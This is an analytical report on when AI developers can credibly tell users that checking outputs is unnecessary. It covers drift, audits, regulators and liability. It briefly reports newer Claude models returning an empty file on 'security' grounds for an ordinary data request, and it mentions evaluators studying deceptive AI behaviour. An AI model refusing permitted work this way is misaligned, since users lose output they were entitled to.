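Seven months after the launch, physicians were still approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described reduced human oversight as a plan that depended on the safety results. Doctronic may be a different system by the time oversight is reduced. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would make it less overcautious, but the early agreement rates would no longer apply to the system patients use.

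Utah has meanwhile widened its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state had four trials, with Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on. The state has also asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. One of its ideas for permanent rules is a licence that would combine training evaluated by the FDA, a "digital residency" monitored by the state and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

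Yesil reports that the newer trials include first prescriptions for acne. This is a bigger step than adding more drugs to the renewal list. When Doctronic renews a prescription, a clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the medicine, and the patient has usually taken it without serious trouble. None of this has happened before a first prescription, so Utah would need to start again with direct supervision, whatever agreement rate Doctronic achieves on renewals.

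## Keeping the claim true as models and users change

Like Doctronic's early agreement rates, evidence that people don't need to check outputs can go out of date. Developers replace their models every few months, people find new uses for them, and the claim itself gives people a reason to behave differently.

### Changes between and within versions

A product can get worse while its model stays the same, as happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Users complained about the quality of its work for six weeks in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the complaints to three unrelated product changes, none of which altered the underlying models. On March 4, for example, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because the screen seemed to freeze while the model reasoned.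 On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which combined with other changes to make the code the assistant wrote worse.

Anthropic says that neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first, and that it struggled to tell the early complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A similar decline in a postage chatbot could last much longer, because programmers find out fairly quickly when code doesn't work, while someone who pays the wrong postage may never learn why the letter came back.

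Outsiders have also reported that a model's behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to a newer version. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

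Even a model name that includes a date may not guarantee that the model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents and measured how strongly the evaluations were linked to the agents' preferences. The measure averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls an unannounced update to the model the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the experiment could also produce eight results of exactly zero, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

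Newer versions can also fail at tasks that older ones managed. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 3.5 produced the requested data file from a prompt with missing information, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty file, citing security concerns. The empty file may be the better response, but it would break a program that expected the older model's output.

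### Which updates void the evidence

The evidence should no longer count after any update that could change the answers users get in the domain. Such updates include a new model, new instructions, a different amount of reasoning, and a new tool or data source. A developer shouldn't rely on intuition to decide which of these are harmless, since few people would expect that asking for shorter answers can make a model's code worse.

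The developer doesn't always have to grade everything again. *RADE* (2026) proposes running each update on a fixed set of old questions and a fresh set that reflects changes in use, then estimating how often successive versions produce different outcomes:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of response version *t* gives to request *x*, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. Because *D* compares only these types, it does not detect, for example, a wrong price that replaces a right one. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well.

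A developer can save a lot of grading by also comparing the content of the two versions' answers. Suppose it puts 100,000 old postage questions to both versions, and a program finds that the quoted prices differ in 80 cases. Where the prices match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the change in the error rate depends only on those 80. If only the new version is right in 50, only the old one is right in 20, and both are wrong in 10, the error rate has fallen by 0.03 percentage points, though the 20 new errors still need attention.

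The saving is smaller for free text, because a model's answers vary from run to run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a study of two 2023 models in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At those rates, 100,000 questions would produce thousands of differences even without an update. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) also reports that there is no dependable way to identify which answers got worse after an update.

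After a small change to instructions or settings, the developer only needs to compare results on old questions and grade a fresh sample. A new underlying model should have to pass the full test again, because it may make errors where nobody has checked.

### Changes in the questions

A model's error rate can rise without any update if users start asking harder questions. A developer can watch for this without grading answers, by comparing this month's questions with those in the test. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on records from two hospitals. It used a score calculated from 34 patient measurements to detect when a batch of records came from a different hospital than the reference data. With batches of 500 patients, the score flagged every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms, but it was much less reliable with batches of 25. A chatbot's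 developer could track the language, length and topic of questions in a similar way.

Such a score can't detect a change in the right answers. When the postal service raises its prices, people ask the same questions as before, but the old answers are wrong. The developer should keep a calendar of scheduled changes like this and retest before each one.

### How the claim changes its users

The claim is meant to make people check less, and in *REPLACE-BG*, the glucose monitor trial, permission to skip routine checks roughly halved fingersticks. When users check less, they also report fewer errors to the developer. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, 0.1% of them wrong, and 40% of users check their answers and catch 90% of the errors in them. They notice 360 errors, and if they report one in ten, the developer gets 36 complaints. If the error rate doubles after the claim and only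 10% of users still check, they notice 180 errors and send 18 complaints, half as many as before despite twice as many errors.

People may also bring riskier questions. If 1% of postage questions concern a court deadline or a job application, and the claim attracts people who used to ask at the counter, that share might rise to 3%. Serious errors would then triple even if the error rate stayed the same. This is a prediction, which the developer could test by showing the claim to a random half of users and comparing what the two groups go on to ask.

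### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical AI also want to improve their products after approval, but a significant change normally needs new permission from the FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve a set of future changes along with the device. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker describes each planned change, sets out how it will develop and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. The maker compares each new version with both the original and the previous one. If a version fails criteria set in advance, and the failure isn't due to something outside the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

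Comparing each update with the original prevents a slow decline. If each update only had to score within two points of the last, five updates could lower the score by ten points without any of them failing.

A webinar on the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), gives the example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging with a special drug. The software's change control plan allows retraining to make it faster if sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. A version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no new application, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan doesn't mention that change.

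*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, which reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required it to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first version, a generous margin given that the first had found only 41% of cases. On 300 patients, the new version's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1) and its specificity 1.4 points higher, so it passed. Several of the researchers work for the maker. The study also reused the 300 patients from the first version's validation, which makes the comparison more precise but would be risky to repeat for every update.

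Change control plans suit updates that a developer can describe beforehand, such as adding next year's postal prices or a second language. They don't suit replacing the whole model, because nobody can list in advance what will change. The FDA recommends that plans contain a small number of specific changes that stay within the product's intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan doesn't permit unrestricted model replacement. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act also requires no new assessment for changes that a provider has defined in advance, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

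An AI developer could adapt the idea by getting approval for the test instead of the change. Any new version could then be used in the domain if it passed on fresh questions and the developer recorded every failed attempt. This would work well for postage, where a program can do nearly all the grading, but it would be expensive for medicines. If experts need 5,000 hours to grade 30,000 answers, a developer that replaces its model every three months would need 20,000 hours of expert grading a year. The developer would probably do better to keep the tested version for questions about medicines and use the new model for everything else.

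### An audit that can notice a doubling

Even without a known change in the model or its users, the developer should grade a random sample of real answers every month. Suppose a chatbot's error rate is 0.1% and the highest acceptable rate is 0.2%. In 10,000 answers, the developer should expect about 10 errors, or 20 if the rate has doubled. Both counts vary by chance, so the developer needs an alarm threshold between them. A threshold of 16 errors gives about a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal month and an 84% chance of detecting a doubling.

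The table compares audits of different sizes. Each uses the lowest threshold that keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

| Answers graded each month | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of noticing a doubling | Average time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% | 14% | 7 months |
| 3,000 | 7 | 3% | 39% | 2.5 months |
| 10,000 | 16 | 5% | 84% | 1.2 months |
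| 30,000 | 40 | 5% | over 99% | 1 month |

If the chatbot gives a million answers a month, a doubling of the error rate adds 1,000 wrong answers each month. With the smallest audit, users would get about 7,000 extra wrong answers on average before the alarm, compared with about 1,200 when the developer grades 10,000 answers. But if the error rate rose tenfold, grading only 1,000 answers would reveal it 99% of the time.

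These chances depend on how many answers the developer grades, not on the percentage. Utah's plan to review 5–10% of renewals each month could therefore be a strong audit or a very weak one, depending on how many people use the service.

An audit can also miss a failure confined to a small part of the domain. Suppose 1% of questions are about parcels to islands, and an update raises the error rate on these from 0.1% to 5%. The expected number of errors in 10,000 answers rises only from 10 to about 15, which would trigger the alarm 42% of the time. But about five of those errors would be about islands, where the developer would normally expect one every ten months. Auditors should therefore sort errors by type as well as count them.

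Audits are little use for very rare errors. The developer would have to grade a million answers a month to notice, with the same reliability, that serious errors had doubled from one in 100,000 answers. For these errors, it has to investigate individual reports of harm instead. It still needs audits because such reports can miss a gradual decline in accuracy. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the FDA's database of harmful events can't capture such a decline, because it isn't a reportable event.

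### Permission removed for one domain

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) withdrew Waymo's permission to run driverless cars in one domain, the state's freeways. Rides on city streets continued. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 on November 5. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic.

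Waymo said that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The DMV acted on repeated near misses without waiting for a crash. Waymo's overall figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers rightly didn't settle the matter, because an average over all roads is weak evidence of safety around freeway roadworks. A chatbot's developer should likewise treat a cluster of dangerous answers as a reason to act, even if nobody has followed them.

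Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 incidents in federal records in which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway construction areas. Waymo paused freeway rides in May, issued a recall, and resumed later in the year, but the correction failed. Potter reports that the DMV now wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no date for lifting the ban. When an AI developer fixes a reported error, its model should also have to pass a test on new questions, since the fix may work only for the cases that prompted it.

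The DMV has also used a much broader sanction, suspending all the permits that let another company, Cruise, run cars without a safety driver (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). Rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let it limit a fleet by location, speed, weather or size. Narrow restrictions like these are easier to impose early because they disrupt the company and its customers less. An AI developer's claims can be restricted this narrowly only if the developer has kept its claims and evidence separate for each domain.

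### Triggers, notice and expiry

A developer should decide what will end the claim before it makes it. Any of these events should restore the advice to check:

- A monthly audit reaches its threshold and a second sample confirms the result.
- Someone reports a serious error and the developer can reproduce it.
- The questions no longer resemble those in the test.
- An update reaches users before it has passed its tests.
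- The developer misses an audit.

The first trigger includes a second sample because a 5% chance of a false alarm each month adds up to about a 45% chance over a year, and users may stop taking the advice to verify seriously if it changes often. If the developer grades another 10,000 answers and restores the advice only when both samples reach 16 errors, the yearly chance of restoring it by mistake falls to about 3%. The chance of catching a doubling of the error rate in any one month also falls, from 84% to 71%, which is acceptable for answers about postage. For answers about medicines, the developer should restore the advice at the first alarm and investigate afterwards.

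Afdideh and colleagues decide separately whether to release a new version and whether the current one is still safe. This matters most when the current version is failing and its replacement hasn't passed either, because the developer then has no version that supports the claim and has to withdraw it.

The developer should show users the notice of withdrawal next to the answers it affects, not in revised terms of use. It should also contact people who have already received doubtful answers, since some may not have acted on them yet. To identify them, it has to record which model version produced each answer, much as Abbott was able to trace its faulty glucose sensors to one production line.

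The claim should also have an expiry date, such as six months after the test, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Otherwise it could outlast its evidence because nobody checked. Renewal needn't take much work if the version hasn't changed. For example, if monthly audits of 10,000 answers find 60 errors in total over six months, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 0.12%, well below the 0.2% limit.

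### Whether users would start checking again

Withdrawing the claim protects people only if they start checking again, and they may not. General warnings had weak effects in the experiments on chatbot warnings described earlier, which is discouraging. That evidence is indirect, because none of the experiments told people to stop checking and then reversed the instruction.

The developer should weigh this risk when it first considers dropping the advice. In the earlier example, 40% of users checked and caught nine errors in ten. Suppose the error rate doubles to 0.2%, the developer withdraws the claim, and only half of those users start checking again. Users would then catch 360 of the 2,000 wrong answers each month, instead of the 720 they would have caught if the developer had never told them they didn't need to check.

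This objection is strong when the developer can only give advice, but weaker when it can change the product. Waymo took its cars off the freeways rather than asking passengers to watch for roadworks. Similarly, if a postage chatbot fails its audit, the developer could make it link to the official price table instead of quoting prices, which would protect even users who never read the notice.

The developer can also rehearse withdrawing the claim while the system is working well. It could restore the advice to check answers for a random 5% of users for a month and measure how many open the price list before they buy a stamp. If few do, its withdrawal plan should rely on switching off the answers rather than on telling users to check them.

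## Who must prove the claim, and who pays if it is false

A developer has little reason to pay for graded tests, monthly audits and withdrawal plans unless it needs them before it can drop its advice to check outputs. If nobody has measured the error rate, users should keep checking when the developer bears the burden of proof, but the developer can tell them to stop when its critics bear it. The standard of proof, or how much evidence is enough, is a separate matter. In most civil lawsuits, for example, the person who sues bears the burden of proof but only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

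### Reasons to put the burden on the developer

The developer should have to prove that users no longer need to verify outputs, and the simplest reason is that the developer makes the claim. Telling users to keep checking is also a claim, since it implies that checks are worth their time, but users can test it by checking a few answers and seeing how often that helps. Users who follow advice to stop checking no longer collect the evidence that would show the advice was wrong.

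The developer also gains from the claim, because people use a product more when it takes less effort. This gives outsiders a reason to distrust the developer's tests, but it doesn't by itself settle who should have to prove the claim, because a charity with nothing to gain could be equally mistaken about its chatbot.

A better reason for making the developer prove the claim is that it holds the data. It knows what people ask, which version answered them and how many earlier versions failed the test. Critics trying to show that the error rate is above 1% would have to write their own questions, and the developer could always reply that real users ask different ones.

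Finally, the developer creates the risk and can usually measure it with the least work. If a million users each spend a minute checking an answer, they spend almost 17,000 hours in total, whereas two graders who both check the same 3,000 answers, at five minutes per answer, spend a combined 500 hours.

These reasons apply to whichever company makes the statement, even if another company trained the model. An airline that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's model knows its own fares and sees its customers' questions. If it tells customers they can rely on the chatbot's answers, it should have to show that this is true.

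### Whether the cost of delay shifts the burden

Waiting for evidence can also hurt people, especially those with no expert to turn to. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of how New York's courts and bar associations regulate AI, cites an estimate that low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For many of them, a chatbot is the only help available, and telling them to confirm its answers with a lawyer is useless if they can't afford one.

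The argument is weaker here than for a new medicine, because patients can't take an unapproved medicine, while anyone can use a chatbot that comes with a warning. Delay in removing the warning does harm only if the warning discourages people from using the chatbot or makes them waste effort. Suppose 1,000 tenants need to know the deadline for answering an eviction claim. On their own, 20% would get it wrong, compared with 3% using the chatbot. Tenants who use the chatbot and see the warning catch a third of the errors by checking.

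If the warning deters 100 of the 1,000 tenants, it causes 17 extra mistakes and prevents nine among the other 900, so it does more harm than good. If it deters only 20, it causes about three mistakes and prevents about ten. The case for dropping the warning therefore depends on how many people it deters, and the developer is best placed to measure that by showing it to some users and not to others.

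Even where the warning does harm, that only lowers the standard of proof. If people have no other help, a false claim might do only twice as much harm as a true one does good. By the earlier rule for acting under uncertainty, the developer could then accept up to a 33% chance of being wrong, but would still have to produce evidence that the chance is that low.

Making critics prove that a chatbot is too unreliable would also reward developers for not testing. A developer that had tested nothing would be harder to challenge than one that had published an error rate of 2%. The Cicero Institute's licensing template, with its presumption in favour of AI services, comes close to putting the burden of proof on critics.

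To limit delay, whoever judges the evidence should decide promptly and tell the developer what is missing. Once a developer has passed a properly designed test, anyone who still wants users to check outputs should have to point to a flaw in the test or a risk it left out. While waiting for a decision, the developer can publish the chatbot's error rate, so that a tenant with no lawyer can at least compare the chatbot with guessing.

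### What an advertiser must know before it speaks

US advertising law already puts much of the burden of supporting a claim on the company that makes it. Since the early 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's main consumer protection agency, has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis, called substantiation, for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one and the cost of getting the evidence. An advertiser that says tests prove its claim must have those tests.

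DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC did not have to measure how often the service was wrong to bring this charge. The final order, which the commissioners approved in January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the settlement. It also bars the company from advertising that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

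Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review. The FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing, although Workado had said the model was developed using blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The final order of August 2025 requires Workado to have reliable evidence when it makes a claim and to keep that evidence. It also requires annual compliance reports for four years, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

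The closest case to a developer dropping its advice to verify outputs involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. Its marketing said the product did this for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces also advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. These claims led four major Texas hospitals to give the company patient data, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

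By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If two clinicians spent five minutes each on every output, the grading would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's full-time work. A hospital cannot tell from the advertised rate whether anyone did that work, or how the company distinguished severe errors from mild ones.

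The Texas Attorney General concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate". In the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. Healthcare Dive reports that the company denied wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and paid nothing. Neither side proved in court whether the rate was accurate.

All three cases ended in settlements, which shows a limit of this system. An advertiser needs evidence before making a claim, but nobody has to examine it until a regulator investigates. If the case goes to court, the regulator has to prove the evidence was inadequate. Consumers who sue can be in a weaker position. California's courts, for example, have held that private plaintiffs must prove an advertising claim false, not merely unsupported.

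### Permission first, and how a sentence can change a product's legal class

US medical device law requires the maker of a high-risk device to give the FDA valid scientific evidence before selling it for a particular purpose. The evidence must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for that purpose. Dexcom had to go through this process to drop its fingerstick instruction, even though its glucose monitor was already on sale. Most medium-risk devices go through a less demanding process, in which the maker shows that the device is similar to an existing product.

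Whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether its users are supposed to check it. A 2016 US law excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions. To be excluded, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as a patient's records, and must give its recommendations to health professionals. It must also let those professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

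In its January 2026 guidance on this test, the FDA expects the software to give professionals enough information about its inputs, logic and supporting evidence to reach their own judgement. The guidance is more lenient than the previous version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

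Suppose a company sells doctors a tool that recommends drug doses and shows the guideline and patient data behind each one. If the company tells doctors to review that basis, the tool may be excluded from medical device law. If it says they no longer need to, it is telling them they can rely primarily on the tool, which the exclusion does not allow. The product may then need the FDA's permission, even though its code hasn't changed.

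The exclusion doesn't cover software for patients. A general-purpose chatbot stays outside device law mainly because its developer doesn't intend it for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can infer intent from what a company says about its product, and telling users they don't need to check the chatbot's answers about insulin would be strong evidence of a medical purpose.

The EU's AI Act draws a similar boundary. It lists recruitment among its sensitive uses, but exempts some systems that only prepare or refine a person's assessment. A recruitment tool would be hard to fit into that exemption if its maker said that nobody needs to review its rankings. US legal services companies also try to avoid practising law without a licence. LegalZoom, which prepares legal documents, tells customers that it isn't a law firm, and South Carolina's highest court ruled in 2014 that its form-filling service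 was lawful, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). States define legal practice differently, but a developer that told people to act on tailored legal advice without a lawyer would be moving closer to practising law.

These rules sensibly require more evidence from a company that asks people to rely on its product. But they also give developers a reason to keep warnings that users ignore. A company whose users already accept every answer can avoid a costly review by continuing to tell them to check. Regulators could reduce this incentive by considering how people use a product as well as its label.

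### Proving a defect after someone is hurt

Product liability law applies only after harm has happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and holds makers responsible for defects that come from updates under their control. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the maker was careless.

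The directive makes that proof easier in two ways. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely but the case is so technical that proving it would be excessively difficult. The maker can then try to rebut the presumption, and a developer with sealed tests, graded samples and records of each version would be much better placed to do so than one with only a good average score.

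Dropping the advice to verify outputs could make a defect easier to prove. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its presentation and instructions when deciding how much safety that is. If a developer tells users that answers about doses need no checking, they are entitled to expect more safety than if it tells them to ask a pharmacist. The developer also can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

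It is less certain that a wrong answer counts as a defect. In a case the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A developer could argue that its chatbot only supplies information, but an injured user could answer that the software that generated the advice is a product and malfunctioned.

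The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. A wrong insulin dose could therefore lead to a claim, but a returned letter or a missed tax deduction could not. People with purely financial losses have to rely on contract law or national rules about careless statements.

### Lawyers have to collect the evidence themselves

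Legal practice puts the burden on the user. In July 2024, the American Bar Association, the largest US lawyers' organisation, said in Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results", as Williams quotes the opinion.

This follows the same logic as dropping verification advice, except that each lawyer does the testing. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts first tests the tool on a smaller set. If those summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not have to read all the remaining contracts. Suppose the lawyer tests 20 contracts out of 500 and finds no errors. The upper confidence bound on the error rate is 14%, so nearly 70 of the other summaries could still be wrong. A lawyer who knew this might not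 consider the test a reasonable basis for relying on the rest, but few small firms could check the 300 contracts needed to lower the bound to 1%.

New York's courts adopted a policy in 2026 that permits AI and offers judges a model rule. Where a judge adopts the rule, anyone who uses AI in a court filing, including people without lawyers, must review the filing carefully and independently ensure that it contains no invented cases or statutes. By signing the filing, they certify that they have done this, and a judge can punish them if they didn't do it properly.

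Williams examined this policy and the ethics opinions, bar reports and training materials around it. Several of them call for error rates that nobody has measured. Trainers tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate and whether that rate is acceptable. A bar report advises legal aid organisations to track error rates among their own measures of success. Court technology experts tell judges to find independent tests or run their own. Yet the state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

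Instead of this evidence, the institutions require training, written policies and human review. Williams describes a Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. To assess an expert witness's use of Copilot, a judge in a 2024 New York case asked it the same investment question on three court computers and got three different answers. The experiment was sensible, but it shows that the rules distribute the work badly. Thousands of lawyers and judges run tiny tests that nobody can combine, when the developers could run one large test for all of them.

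Statistical methods can be applied to generated documents even though each one is unique, and Williams goes too far in arguing otherwise. Each patient's chest X-ray is unique too, but researchers can still draw a random sample and count the mistakes. Williams' own proposal to report failure rates for each type of legal task depends on doing the same with documents. The main difficulty is the work of grading, particularly for omissions, because an expert may have to repeat the research to find out whether a brief missed an important case.

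One kind of legal software has overcome this problem. For more than a decade, US courts have accepted programs that search large document collections for evidence relevant to a lawsuit. The collection is fixed, lawyers can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the parties accept that the software will miss some percentage of relevant documents. A developer would find it easiest to stop telling users to verify outputs on legal tasks that share these features, such as finding every renewal date in a set of leases.

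A developer also can't exempt users from a court's requirement to check what they file. If it told people representing themselves that they didn't need to check case citations, and they filed an invented one, the judge could punish them even though they had followed the developer's advice. Any statement that users no longer need to verify outputs has to exclude uses where the law requires a person to check.

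### Court rulings on chatbots' statements

A company can be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, as Air Canada was in 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, which was not the airline's policy. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled against the airline, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

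The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page of its website, which the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason for customers to have to double-check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$800. This small-claims body's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is consistent with placing the burden on the company that makes the statement.

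In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. Among its other reasons, the court noted that the journalist had checked the story and found it false.

A developer that stops advising users to verify outputs in a domain can no longer point to that warning if an answer there does harm. Giving up this protection makes its claim that users no longer need to verify a little more credible, even without a guarantee. The lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed read OpenAI's terms on legal and medical advice as an attempt to shift responsibility to users, though one of them, Oliver Roberts, doubted that this would be enough as a legal defence.

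### Warranties and insurance as evidence

A warranty can be evidence because it costs more to offer on a bad product than on a good one. Suppose a developer promises to pay $1,000 whenever someone acts on a wrong answer in a certain domain. If 0.1% of answers are wrong and people act on all of them, the promise costs $1 per answer. If 1% are wrong, it costs $10. A developer that expects the higher rate would find the promise much harder to afford, so outsiders can learn something from a developer's willingness to make it.

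A warranty is much weaker evidence if people rarely notice errors. If only one victim in 50 notices the error and makes a claim, the cost falls to 2 cents an answer for the accurate chatbot and 20 cents for the inaccurate one. A large company might willingly pay either to win customers. A low cap on payments weakens the evidence further. Warranties are therefore better evidence about errors people usually notice, such as wrong postage, than about errors they never discover, such as a missed tax deduction.

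Insurance adds the judgement of a company that loses money if the developer is wrong. Munich Re, a German insurer, has sold cover for the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for losses from AI errors through the Lloyd's market. If an insurer charged 2 cents per answer and paid $1,000 per claim, it would have to expect fewer than one claim in 50,000 answers to make a profit. But the insurer is estimating claims, not errors, so its estimate has the same weakness as a warranty.

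Insurers also find it hard to price mistakes that repeat, because a single fault can produce all the claims at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A lack of insurance therefore doesn't prove that a system is unreliable. A developer may fail to find cover because its product is new or because its errors could happen at once, even if they are rare.

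### Saying "no need to check" while disclaiming reliance

A developer's website might tell users that they don't need to check answers about postage, while its terms of use still say that users must evaluate every output and may not rely on any of them. The developer would benefit commercially from the claim and still be legally protected by its terms.

A developer can tell users they no longer need to verify outputs and still refuse to guarantee each answer. But it contradicts itself if it also requires users to check every output, because they can't follow both the requirement and the advice.

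US law gives limited protection to a company whose disclaimers contradict its claims. The FTC considers a misleading headline claim deceptive even if the small print corrects it. Under the sales law that most states share, a factual statement about goods can create a warranty even if the seller never uses the word "warranty", and a general disclaimer can't easily cancel it. That law was written for goods, so it is less clear how far it applies to an online chatbot.

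To make a credible claim, the developer should at least amend its terms for the named domain and promise not to argue in court that a user ought to have checked an answer covered by the claim. This would cost less than a full warranty, because users would still have to prove that the answer was wrong and had caused a loss. A developer that refused would be asking users to accept a risk that it wouldn't accept itself.

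### Who should run the tests

A developer can bear the burden of proof without grading its own system. Because the developer has the most reason to want a pass, an outside party should select the questions, supervise the grading and publish the result. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators study risks such as deceptive behaviour, not the accuracy of everyday answers, but their contracts show what terms developers currently accept.

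Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

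OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), but the programme OpenAI announced in November gives four organisations narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research has agreed on a longer project, described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the project's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

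| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected evaluations | Six people for four months, within agreed limits |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
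| Main limit on publishing | Redacted material | Redacted material and results on internal-only models | Redacted material, and staff discussions that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't verify |

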